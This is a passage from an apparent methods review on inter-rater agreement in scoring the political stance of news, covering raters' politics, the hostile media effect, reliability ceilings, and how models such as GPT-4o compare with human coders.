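More categories don't always mean less agreement, especially when the categories have an order. The television assistants reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 when they rated which side 250 segments favoured on an 11-point scale, but a kappa of only 0.66 when they sorted the same segments into 12 topics. This is probably because weighted kappa gives partial credit to raters who choose 3 and 4, whereas raters who choose "US elections" and "presidential administration" get none. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people find it easier to tell which side a segment favours than what it is about. An 800-word segment can also contain two stories, which makes it harder to agree on a single topic.

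Raters have less evidence to judge from when a text is short. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), annotators read whole articles and marked the passages they considered biased. Before they discussed their choices, the overlap between annotators, measured by F1 score (where 1 means identical passages), was 0.34 for bias through the selection of information and 0.14 for bias through wording. Length does not fully explain the low overlap, because finding biased passages is harder than judging a passage that someone else has picked out. Wang and colleagues' researchers agreed closely on items averaging only about 77 words, so a short text seems to be enough if it contains a clear signal.

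Agreement also depends on which property people rate. When Wessel and colleagues' participants rated the same articles for four kinds of bias, alpha was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for bias through context, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The raters, articles and scale were the same, so the difference must come from the property or its definition. The researchers infer that people share an idea of political bias comparatively well, which is encouraging for stance scoring, although 0.56 is still modest. Across all four kinds, 63 per cent of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other on the six-point scale, compared with the 44 per cent expected if people chose numbers at random.

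### The choice of articles

The largest influence on these figures may be how far apart the articles are, because people agree more easily on how to rank articles that differ widely than articles that are close together.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every article has a true score on a scale from 0 to 100, and each rater's score is that true score plus a random error. Let *T* be the standard deviation of the true scores, a measure of how widely the articles are spread, and *E* the standard deviation of the errors. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores is:

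*r* = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

The correlation between two raters' scores is higher when the articles differ more, even if the raters are equally careful. For example, two raters might each make errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher picks articles to cover the whole scale, the articles' true scores might have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation would be 625 / (625 + 100) = 0.86. In a more typical sample, where most articles sit near the middle, that standard deviation might be 8 points, and the correlation would be 64 / (64 + 100) = 0.39. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the raters' scores for the same article differ by about 11 points on average in both samples.

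To cover the whole scale, Dutta and colleagues divided GPT-4o's scores into ten ranges, picked a range at random for each segment, and then picked a topic and a segment within that range. Only 9 of the 86,131 segments that GPT-4o had scored fell in the lowest, most liberal range, from 0 to 9, which was too few to fill it. The 250 segments chosen contain far more strongly partisan material than an ordinary day's television. The kappa of 0.88 shows that trained people can agree when partisanship varies widely. Agreement on a random sample would probably be lower, especially for ABC, CBS and NBC, whose programmes mostly scored close to 50.

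The 60 items that Wang and colleagues used were also balanced, with 20 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. The Dutch articles came from ordinary newspapers, and subscribers put about 80 per cent of their usable ratings in the two least biased categories, which left little variation for raters to agree about. Low agreement in that study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Dutch subscribers are much worse judges than American research assistants. But a balanced sample doesn't guarantee high agreement either, since the American crowd workers rated one and their agreement was only 0.18.

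Researchers can unintentionally change the agreement expected by chance when they change the mix of articles. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) had 2,659 neutral, 1,148 left-leaning and 627 right-leaning news articles, as labelled by two experts and a third person who settled their disagreements. For the validation set, the researchers cut the neutral articles to match the number of left-leaning ones. If two raters used the labels in each set's proportions, the cut would lower chance agreement from about 45 to 35 per cent. If they agreed on 74 per cent of articles in both sets, their kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.60.

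A sample that spans the scale tests whether raters can recognise partisan material, while a random sample tests whether they can distinguish between the articles that readers usually meet. The second task is harder, and it is the relevant one for anyone who plans to score every article on a website. Researchers with a balanced sample can still estimate agreement for the whole collection if they know how likely each item was to be chosen. Dutta and colleagues have those probabilities and use them to adjust their regression on rhetorical features. They could apply the same weights to the assistants' agreement, but the estimate would be less precise because a few segments would stand for most of the collection.

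### Where people disagree

People seem to disagree most about articles on the border between centre and one side, whereas the simple model assumes that errors are equally large everywhere on the scale. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two trained researchers disagreed on only 5 of 60 items, mostly by one step and rarely with one choosing left and the other right. They mainly differed over how much slant an article needs before it stops being centrist. Both used "centre" more often than the publishers' ratings would suggest.

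The hardest items were largely factual but had selective emphasis or suggestive wording. The researchers agreed most readily about articles with open advocacy or strong criticism. Similarly, when Wessel and colleagues varied the definition of political bias, ratings near the middle of the scale from no bias to strong bias moved more than those at either end. The middle of that scale is where a reader is unsure whether an article is slanted at all, not the political centre.

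Crowd workers disagree about direction more often. In *BiasLab*, Solaiman (2025) had two Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 300 political articles by its tone toward each party. In 30 cases (10 per cent), one worker's ratings placed the article on the left and the other's placed it on the right. The other 270 include articles on which the workers only partly agreed, because Solaiman counted a "centre" label paired with a left or right label as agreement and kept the partisan label. He did this because "centre" often seemed to express uncertainty, and at least one worker appeared to use it as a safe default.

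Of those 270 articles, 72 ended up as centre and 198 as left or right. If both workers took a side on all 198, they contradicted each other on 30 of the 228 articles where both took a side, or 13 per cent. The true share is higher if either worker labelled any of the 198 "centre". The sample contained no articles from centrist outlets, which probably created more opportunities for such conflicts than an ordinary day's news would. In an earlier trial with 16 articles, some workers judged by topic alone and treated any criticism of Donald Trump as left-leaning, which may be one cause of the conflicts.

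Labels from trained raters therefore show which side a clearly partisan article favours more reliably than they show how many articles favour neither side. A small change in the threshold for "centre" can move many articles into or out of that category without changing any from left-leaning to right-leaning.

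## When raters disagree, is there a right answer to score against?

Whether there is a right answer depends on why the raters disagree. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace variation in human labels to ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes. If two people disagree about an article because one of them skimmed it, there may well be a right answer, and adding raters will bring the score closer to it. But if they disagree because one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, more ratings only give a better estimate of the average opinion in whatever group the raters come from.

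### Do raters' own politics affect their scores?

Labellers' politics may affect how they label political news, although researchers who build datasets often assume otherwise. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, tested this assumption on individually labelled articles and warn that it could be wrong even for a small dataset. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that annotators' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels for both American images and Dutch texts.

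Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, studied where such differences come from, using Reddit posts instead of news. They showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of posts about the same politician, party, place or ideology. One post came from a user who was probably left-leaning and the other from one who was probably right-leaning, and the workers had to say which was which. After the researchers removed 22 people who did badly on easy screening questions, the data covered 158 workers and 630 pairs, and agreement between workers had an alpha of 0.39.

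Left-leaning and right-leaning workers gave different majority answers more often than any other pair of groups. They differed most over prominent partisan subjects, such as Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi. Workers were also less likely to attribute abuse of an opponent to someone who shared their politics. For example, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think a conservative had written a post calling Biden a "pedophile".

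But politics explained only part of the disagreement, because workers with the same politics agreed about as closely as workers overall. Alpha was 0.43 among the 89 left-leaning workers, 0.37 among the 43 right-leaning ones and 0.33 among the 26 in the centre.

The most direct test is *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in 2023. Participants read short statements attributed to a party and said whether the party supported a policy, opposed it, or took no stance. Some people read explicit statements, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult. Others read vague ones, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers also replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants.

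Almost all participants understood the explicit statements correctly, and the distance between their politics and the party's made practically no difference. The researchers also tried several other measures of ideology, including whether the participant had voted for the party, and found no overall effect.

The vague statements were harder. Strictly speaking, they contained no stance, but many people inferred one. In the Netherlands, the chance of a correct answer rose by about ten percentage points as ideological distance increased. In the United States, it fell by about five points, but only under a more lenient definition of "correct" that was not in the researchers' registered plan. Because the effects go in opposite directions and use different definitions, they are weak evidence for any general rule about how ideology affects raters.

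The party's name mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, hiding it raised the share of correct answers to vague statements by about 15 percentage points. When people could see the name, they seem to have used what they already knew about the party to interpret these statements, whichever side they were on.

The participants judged single sentences, and a whole article gives readers more context. But van der Velden and colleagues expect vague statements to be the norm in political reporting. If so, many articles contain both claims whose stance nearly everyone can identify and claims that readers have to interpret.

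Two studies of news found no effect of raters' politics. In Wang and colleagues' study, political leaning did not significantly predict how the 124 crowd workers first labelled an item. But only 21 of the workers were Republicans, compared with 68 Democrats and 30 independents, so the average item had only one rating from a Republican. By a rough calculation that treats all the ratings as independent, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between Democrats' and Republicans' labels equal to a third of the distance from left to centre. It could easily have missed a smaller gap. The researchers chose their sample size to test the effect of AI explanations, not of politics.

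Budak and colleagues found no correlation between ratings and the raters' stated party, and this result is harder to dismiss because it rests on far more ratings. But about two-thirds of the descriptive articles in most mainstream outlets received a neutral score, so raters' politics could strongly affect the scores of a small number of heated articles without producing much of a correlation across the whole sample.

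### The hostile media effect

The classic evidence that raters' politics can matter a great deal comes from *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985). In September 1982, militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued fiercely about Israel's responsibility. In the study, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre, then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

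| Students | Number | Average rating | References to Israel seen as favourable | References seen as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Israeli | 68 | 2.9 | 16% | 57% |
| Neutral or mixed | 49 | 3.8 | 19% | 54% |
| Pro-Arab | 27 | 6.7 | 42% | 26% |

Each side thought the same broadcasts favoured the other. This is the *hostile media effect*, and the researchers found two mechanisms behind it. Partisans have different standards of fairness, so a viewer who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will find an even-handed report unfair. Partisans also perceive or remember different content, as the last two columns show. When the researchers adjusted for perceived content, the two sides still differed in how biased they found the coverage, so both mechanisms contributed.

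Only the second mechanism is a serious problem for stance scores, because scoring an article's stance doesn't require judging whether the article is fair. If one reader remembers mostly criticism of Democrats and another remembers mostly criticism of Republicans, they will disagree about the article's stance.

The neutral students' average rating was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage really was unfavourable to Israel. American public opinion generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. The neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides.

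Choosing well-informed raters may not help either. Among the partisan students in the study, those who rated their own knowledge highest saw the most bias against their side. They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effects of knowledge and emotion.

The effect does not always appear. The same researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias when they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles after the 1980 presidential election. Few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. This may also explain the result from Budak and colleagues. A hostile media effect would shift Democrats' ratings to the right and Republicans' to the left, so a strong effect across a year of ordinary news should have produced a correlation between ratings and party. Raters'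 politics are probably a bigger problem for articles about wars and close elections than for routine political reporting.

### How disagreement limits a perfect scorer

We assume for now that all disagreement is random, as in the simple model of the previous section. In that model, the true scores have standard deviation *T*, the raters' errors have standard deviation *E*, and two raters' scores correlate at *r* = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²).

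If *k* people rate each article, their errors partly cancel. The variance of the error in their mean falls from *E*² to *E*²/*k*, while the variance of the true scores stays the same. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores:

reliability = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Now imagine a perfect scorer that returns the true score of every article. It will still not correlate perfectly with the raters' mean, because the mean contains leftover error. Its covariance with the mean is *T*², and dividing by the two standard deviations gives *T*² / (*T* × √(*T*² + *E*²/*k*)), which is the square root of the reliability:

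ceiling = √(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

| Correlation between two raters | 1 rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If we treat alpha and weighted kappa as approximate correlations, the top row roughly matches the crowd workers' agreement figures, and the bottom row matches the figure for the three television assistants. A model that correlates at 0.55 with the mean of two raters is nearly perfect judged against the top row but poor judged against the bottom one. With *r* = 0.2, raising the ceiling to 0.95 would take about 37 raters per article.

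The highest correlation a model can reach with human ratings is above the correlation between the raters themselves. If raters correlate with each other at *r* = 0.2, a third rater would correlate at only 0.26 with the mean of the first two, whereas a perfect scorer would reach 0.58. A model can therefore match that mean better than a third person does and still have plenty of room for improvement.

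Researchers sometimes divide a model's correlation by the ceiling to estimate how well the model would match the true scores. A correlation of 0.50 with two raters becomes 0.50 / 0.58 = 0.87. But when agreement is low, this correction is very sensitive to *r*, the correlation between raters. The corrected figure would be 0.98 if *r* were 0.15, and 0.74 if *r* were 0.3. Small samples rarely estimate *r* that precisely, so anyone reporting a corrected figure should give the uncorrected one too.

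### When the errors are not random

The derivation fails when raters disagree systematically. Suppose five raters give an article −2 and five give it +2, while ten raters give a second article 0. Both articles have a mean of 0, so a scorer that returned 0 for each would match the reference labels perfectly, even though no rater thought the first article was neutral.

Such a mean also depends on who the raters are. Averaging the ratings of all 144 students in the Beirut study gives 3.9, which is clearly on the anti-Israel side of the scale. Leaving out the neutral students and giving the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab groups equal weight gives 4.8, which is almost exactly fair. Recruiting another thousand students in the original proportions would make the first average more precise, but we still wouldn't know which average to use.

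Bias shared by the raters causes the opposite problem, because the formula counts it as part of the true score. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, a bias common to all the raters adds an unrelated variance of 1, and each rater's individual errors add 0.5. Two raters will then correlate at 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.96 for a model scored against the mean of three raters. A model that returned the true scores plus the shared bias would reach that ceiling. A model that returned only the true scores would correlate with the raters' mean at just 0.68 and look much worse.

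High agreement therefore shows that raters have something in common, but not necessarily a correct reading of the article. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that a few university students and staff often produce the labels that other researchers treat as the truth.

### Training coders until they agree

One way to handle disagreement is to write a detailed definition, train a few coders to apply it, and have them discuss the cases where they differ. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* tested language models against labels from its three researchers, who settled their disagreements in weekly meetings.

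Discussion between annotators can correct real mistakes. The annotators for *In Plain Sight* sometimes marked the mention of a policy they disliked as negative bias. For example, if an article mentioned that a politician supported an anti-abortion law, a liberal annotator might mark this as bias against him. Talking to a second annotator gave them a chance to reconsider. The annotators also recorded their feelings about the main people and organisations in each story before reading it, so it is at least possible to check for such reactions.

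But discussion can also replace two independent judgements with the view of the more persuasive coder, so researchers should calculate agreement before the coders talk. Wang and colleagues had their two trained researchers discuss every discrepancy, then decided not to use the agreed labels as their main reference, partly because these would have reflected the team's own threshold for calling an article slanted.

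Choosing neutral coders doesn't remove the problem. *You Are What You Read* (2026), which introduces a dataset of Hindi political news, describes all its annotators as politically neutral, with no inclination toward any party, politician or ideology. The neutral students in the Beirut study would have described themselves in similar terms. A stronger check would be to give the same written definition to a second team with different politics and train it separately. If the two teams' scores matched, the agreement would probably be due to the definition. If coders agreed within each team but the two teams' scores differed, each team would have learned a different standard from its training.

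Even so, training is the best choice for some purposes. Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish research about the author of a text from research about its audience. Someone comparing how two newspapers cover immigration needs to apply the same standard to both, even if some readers would prefer a different one. Shifting all the scores equally to the left or right would not change the difference between the newspapers, but a bias against only one side's arguments would.

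### Averaging a politically balanced panel

Another response is to accept that raters have political biases and choose them so that those biases cancel out. Ad Fontes Media has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst evaluate each item together, and AllSides also uses balanced panels. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) reports preliminary evidence that combining judgements from a mixed group of crowd workers may reduce political bias when they identify political content on social media. However, those workers judged only whether a post was political, not which side it favoured.

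Averaging the scores of equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters cancels their bias only if the two sides err by equal amounts in opposite directions. If left-leaning raters place an article one point too far right and right-leaning raters place it three points too far left, their average is one point too far left. Without knowing the true score, we can't tell whether this has happened.

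A balanced panel can also be too small. With one rater from each of three groups and a correlation of 0.2 between raters, the ceiling is only 0.65. Trained analysts probably do better, but adding raters to balance a panel reduces random error no faster than adding any other raters.

Researchers who already have an unbalanced group of raters can weight the ratings instead. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* considers weighting ratings to match the make-up of a target population, as well as adjusting each person's ratings for their identity. Weighting works best with many raters from every group. If only one Republican has rated an article, the weighted score uses that person's rating, quirks included, to represent all Republicans.

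Adjusting the labels requires knowing how far to shift each group's ratings. Yeh and colleagues considered adjusting the ratings from their Dutch newspaper subscribers, nearly half of whom were left-leaning and only about 20 per cent right-leaning. When these readers judged an article's direction, they chose "left" and "progressive" far more often than "right" and "conservative". The raters' politics may have influenced their answers, or the newspapers may really have leaned left. The researchers compared the answers of different political groups but left rescaling them for later work.

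A balanced average is most useful as an estimate of the average rating a defined public would give an article. The choice of public therefore affects what the score measures. A panel that reflects American voters could score the same article differently from a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, without either panel making a mistake.

### Keeping the disagreement

The remaining option is to use an article's full set of ratings as the reference label, instead of a single number. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, describe a shift among computational linguists toward preserving variation between annotators. A good scorer then has to predict how the ratings are spread, which would distinguish an article whose raters split between −2 and +2 from one that everyone scored 0.

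It would also keep articles that other methods discard. *MBIC* left 149 sentences without a label of "biased" or "impartial" because neither label got a majority. Dropping such cases makes a model look more accurate, since the remaining ones are easier.

Measuring the spread of ratings takes many raters, however. If the public were evenly divided over an article, a random panel of ten would split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. Researchers also can't tell from the spread alone why raters disagreed. Five ratings of −2 and five of +2 could come from Democrats and Republicans who read the text differently, from an article with two contradictory halves, or from workers who clicked at random. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know the raters' politics and ask some of them to rate the same article again.

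Reporting a separate score for each political group makes one of these causes visible. It suits research on audiences, because a study of how an article affects Republican voters should use the stance that Republican voters see in it. It would have been most informative for the Beirut broadcasts, where the two partisan groups' averages were 3.8 points apart on a scale spanning eight points.

For ordinary news, scoring articles separately by left-leaning and right-leaning raters may add little. In Shen and Rosé's study, workers within each group disagreed almost as much as the whole sample did, so two group averages would have hidden most of the disagreement, just as one overall average does. Group scores also need enough raters in each group, and they can make it look as if Democrats or Republicans agree among themselves about an article when they don't.

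Researchers can leave the choice of method open by publishing every individual rating with the rater's politics. Others can then calculate an average, reweight it for a different public, or check whether an article divided its readers by party. They can't do any of this if the dataset contains only the final label.

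## How closely do automated scores match human coders?

On the texts tested so far, the better language models agree with trained coders about as well as trained coders agree with one another. The table lists five tests. Dutta and colleagues, Braghieri and colleagues, and Haider and colleagues scored American news on a left-right or party scale. *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) tested models on German news, where one task was to identify a paragraph's stance toward climate policies or climate protesters. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) asked models and students whether Spanish articles criticised local governments, and who was criticising whom.

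| Study | Model | Texts | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | GPT-4o | 250 television segments | Average of 3 trained assistants | Correlation 0.92 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 726 articles | Average of 2 experts, with some ratings replaced by a third person's | Correlation 0.76, rank correlation 0.71 |
| Haider and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 articles | 3 doctoral students, one at a time | Average correlation 0.80 |
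| Puschmann and Meyer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 264 German paragraphs | Majority of 5 coders | Kappa 0.64 |
| Bermejo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 210 Spanish articles | Labels agreed by the researchers | More accurate than students on all 5 tasks |

The results can't be ranked against each other. Even the correlations aren't comparable, because an average of three coders' scores contains less random error than a single coder's.

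### As good as a fourth assistant

In the television study, the researchers converted the three assistants' scores to GPT-4o's scale and averaged them. GPT-4o's scores correlated with that average at 0.92.

That figure is about as high as GPT-4o would have scored if it were a fourth assistant, as careful as the other three. If we treat the assistants' weighted kappa of 0.88 with each other as a correlation and assume random errors, such an assistant would correlate with the average of the other three at √0.88 × 0.98, or about 0.92, where 0.98 is the correlation a perfect scorer would reach.

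The correlation would still have been 0.92 if GPT-4o had placed every segment ten points further left, because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. Dutta and colleagues also report an R² of 0.83, a measure of fit that falls when one set of scores is shifted or stretched relative to the other. With no shift or stretching, the highest possible R² would be 0.85, the square of the correlation, so any overall shift from the assistants' scores was small. The researchers acknowledge that the assistants might share a liberal bias with GPT-4o, which couldn't be detected by comparing their scores.

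Balancing the sample across GPT-4o's own scores probably raised the correlation. It also meant that only about a fifth of the sample came from the two ranges around 50, where a large share of real broadcasts score, so the assistants had few chances to catch partisan segments that the model had scored as neutral.

For a 2022 study, the political scientists Eunji Kim, Yphtach Lelkes and Joshua McCrain had people label television segments as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o's scores correlated less closely with these labels, at 0.80. The choice of segments may not explain the whole drop, because three categories carry less information than an 11-point scale, which would lower the correlation even if the model were equally accurate.

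GPT-4o scored well above the older text methods. The model trained on phrases from Congress reached only 0.225 on the assistants' segments and 0.119 on the 2022 ones. The later word-choice technique reached 0.819, but it works by comparing cable news with broadcast news, so the researchers could test it on only 224 of the 250 segments. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same 224. This is good evidence that context helps, but a scorer that outperforms word counts can still be too inaccurate for a particular use.

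### "Indistinguishable" does not mean "equivalent"

Dutta and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with each assistant separately. The average weighted kappa between the model and an assistant was 0.87, just below the 0.88 between assistants. They used a bootstrap to test whether chance could explain the gap.

In a typical test of this kind, a computer draws 250 segments at random from the original 250, returning each one before the next draw, so some segments appear several times and others not at all. It calculates both kappas for the new sample, records the difference between them, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the differences shows how much the gap depends on which segments happened to be in the sample.

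The p-value was 0.53, meaning that if the model agreed with the assistants as well as they agreed with each other, a gap at least this large would appear in about half of all samples. The researchers correctly call the two levels of agreement "statistically indistinguishable", but a test can miss a real difference if the sample is too small.

To show that a model is good enough, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse than a human coder it may be. Suppose they will accept a kappa up to 0.05 lower. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to +0.01, the model passes. If it runs from −0.10 to +0.08, the model doesn't pass, because its kappa could be 0.10 lower. Neither difference is statistically significant, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases by checking whether the p-value is above 0.05.

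Averages can also hide differences between coders. A more direct way to test whether a model can replace a coder is to leave out one coder at a time and check whether the model or that coder agrees better with the rest. A model might do better than the weakest assistant but worse than the other two. With only three assistants, though, no test can establish how the model would compare with coders in general.

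Even a model that passed could make systematic errors, while an assistant's errors are random. A model that scored every climate story four points too far left might have the same kappa as the assistant, but averaging 100,000 such stories would not remove its error.

### Could the model have remembered the broadcasts?

GPT-4o's scores might have matched the assistants' because its training data included the broadcasts or commentary on them. To check, Dutta and colleagues split the segments at 1 October 2023, the model's knowledge cutoff. The correlation with the assistants' scores was 0.92 for segments broadcast up to that date and 0.94 for later ones, so the match doesn't seem to depend on the material having been in the training data.

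The later group was probably small, because only 18 of the study's 147 months of television fall after the cutoff. If the 250 sampled segments were spread evenly over time, about 30 came from those months.

The check also can't rule out that reputations influenced GPT-4o's scores. Its training data could include older material describing Sean Hannity as a conservative Fox News presenter, so his name could affect the score of a 2024 segment. Researchers could test this by removing the names of stations and presenters and scoring the segments again.

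### Training a model on two experts' ratings

Braghieri and colleagues hired two freelance raters with graduate degrees in political science and criminal justice. The raters saw each article's headline and text but not its publisher. The researchers used 3,033 of the rated articles to fine-tune Gemma 3 and kept 726 to test it. On the test articles, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the raters' average from 0.502 to 0.711. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the articles.

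Testing on new articles prevents the model from succeeding by memorising the training labels. But the same two experts, who both describe themselves as weakly liberal, rated the training and test articles. If they tended to place stories about gun control too far right, the model could learn the same error and get a better test result by repeating it.

The experts' original ratings correlated at 0.56. In the 6 per cent of cases where they took opposite sides, a research assistant rated the article and replaced the rating of the expert he disagreed with. This raised the correlation to 0.72, so a small number of articles had caused much of the disagreement. But the amended ratings are no longer fully independent, because the assistant replaced ratings only where the experts conflicted most. The researchers used 0.72 to calculate a ceiling of 0.91 for their model. The original 0.56 would give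 0.85, and the true ceiling probably lies between the two.

The model's prediction was within half a point of the experts' average for 83 per cent of the test articles, on a scale from −3 to +3. Most articles are near the middle, so a program that answered 0 every time would often be close too. The errors in direction are more informative. Of the articles that the experts had placed on the left or right, the model put 9 per cent on the opposite side. The other 91 per cent include articles that it scored as 0, so it put fewer than 91 per cent on the correct side.

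The researchers also compared the model's scores with Ad Fontes Media's independent ratings of 512 articles from 2019. The correlation was 0.83, higher than the 0.76 with the project's own experts. This is probably partly because Ad Fontes has three analysts rate each article instead of two, which reduces random error. Its articles may also have varied more in stance. Because Ad Fontes uses politically balanced panels, this result is better evidence than the main test that the model learned more than the views of two liberal raters.

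The model's average scores for each outlet correlated at 0.87 with an established measure of outlets' slant. Much of the improvement comes from averaging. The model scored about a million articles from roughly 100 outlets, or around 10,000 per outlet. Its typical error of 0.69 points on one article would shrink to less than 0.01 in an average of that many, if the errors were independent. The correlation is therefore evidence that the model can rank outlets, but it is weak evidence of how well the model scores a single article.

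### Should coders see the model's answer first?

Haider and colleagues originally validated the Media Bias Detector by showing its output to three doctoral students in communication, who each read 50 articles. After each article, the students read GPT-4o's analysis of the article's lean and said how much they agreed with it. They then saw the model's numerical score and could enter a different one. The students fully agreed with the analysis in 73 per cent of cases, somewhat agreed in 13 per cent, and disagreed at least somewhat in 11 per cent.

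The researchers defended this design by arguing that an article can have more than one reasonable score, and that even people with similar backgrounds often disagree. Dashboard visitors also see the model's score before deciding whether it makes sense, so asking the students to do the same shows whether users are likely to find the scores acceptable.

The main objection is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The researchers acknowledged that it could have affected their results. A student who would have scored an article 0 might read a fluent argument for −2 and accept it. The design can also hide disagreement between students, because two who would have chosen −3 and +1 might both accept −1 as reasonable.

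The defence is sound if the aim is to test whether users will accept the scores. But researchers also use the scores to compare newspapers, and a score can seem reasonable and still be too far left or right. To check the scores for that use, coders need to rate the articles before they see the model's scores.

In the version published in *Science Advances*, three doctoral students instead scored 50 articles independently, and Haider and colleagues compared their scores with GPT-4o's. The students' scores correlated with each other at 0.756 on average, while GPT-4o's correlated with individual students' at 0.800. By the same random-error formula as before, a perfect scorer would reach √0.756, or 0.87. GPT-4o's correlation is slightly higher than expected from another student, but lower than expected from a perfect scorer.

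These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 50 articles. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.60 to 0.88 for the students and from 0.68 to 0.89 for the model. The researchers note that the intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence that the two are equal. If the estimates are treated as independent, a rough calculation gives a range for the true difference from 0.13 in the students' favour to 0.22 in the model's. The real range is probably narrower, because both estimates come from the same articles. Like the television sample, this sample was also balanced on GPT-4o's own labels.

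The two checks can't show how strongly the model's answers anchored the coders, because one measured agreement with a written analysis and the other measured a correlation between scores. A randomised experiment could measure this by showing the model's answer to only half the coders and comparing how much closer their scores were to the model's than the other half's were.

### Harder tasks and weaker coders

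Puschmann and Meyer gave the same models three increasingly difficult tasks: deciding whether a text was political, whether it concerned a given issue such as inflation, and whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral toward a climate measure or protest movement. The table shows how well the human coders agreed with each other (alpha) and how well each model agreed with the resulting labels (kappa). The last column is for a small model the researchers fine-tuned for each task.

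| Task | Human coders | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama 3.3 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political or not | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Issue | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Stance | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Stance was the hardest task for both people and models. The small model did slightly better than the large ones on the easier tasks but fell far behind on stance, so a scorer that sorts articles by topic well may still judge their stance poorly. Even Claude, the best model on stance, disagreed with the majority of coders on 24 per cent of paragraphs.

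The table may exaggerate the effect of task difficulty. For the two easier tasks, the researchers tested the models only on texts where the coders had agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. For stance, they used majority votes instead. Only about 1,320 of the study's 36,320 human coding decisions concerned stance (264 paragraphs with five coders each), so the total overstates the evidence on stance.

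Claude's kappa of 0.64 measures its agreement with the majority of five people, while the coders' alpha measures agreement between individuals. Claude's figure is slightly higher, but because of this difference, that doesn't mean it outperformed the coders.

The quality of the human coders also matters. Bermejo and colleagues recruited 146 students from a Spanish university, most of whom read three articles each about a programme to pay off local governments' debts. To prepare reference labels beforehand, one researcher had answered every question for all 210 articles, a second person had checked the answers, and other team members had helped settle disagreements.

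On every task, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched these labels better than the students did. The models generally did better on the cases the researchers had found difficult than the students did on the easy ones. Long articles made most tasks harder for both the models and the students, but the models often did better on long articles than the students did on shorter ones.

The students were an easy standard to meet, however. When two of them answered a yes-or-no question about whether an article criticised the local government, they agreed only 58 per cent of the time. On that question, the two people who prepared the reference labels initially agreed on 91 per cent of articles. The second person received the first one's answers along with the article, so anchoring may have raised that figure.

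The researchers then repeated the comparison with only the more accurate half of the students, who roughly matched GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model tested, but did worse than the other three. Choosing students by their accuracy on the same articles favoured those who had been lucky or had easy articles, so this is a fairly strong result for the models. It doesn't show that the models would beat trained coders, and in the television study GPT-4o only equalled them.

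All the models in these five studies came out between 2023 and 2025. The newest was Grok 4.1 Fast, released in November 2025, which Dutta and colleagues ran on their 250 segments along with three other recent models. None of the four clearly improved on GPT-4o. Models released in 2026 may score stance better, but an improvement would be easier to detect in a sample with more borderline articles and more raters per article.

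### What a sound validation needs

The human raters should score each article independently, before seeing the model's answer or discussing the article with each other. There should be enough raters to estimate how well another human coder would do, which is the fairest standard for a model meant to replace one.

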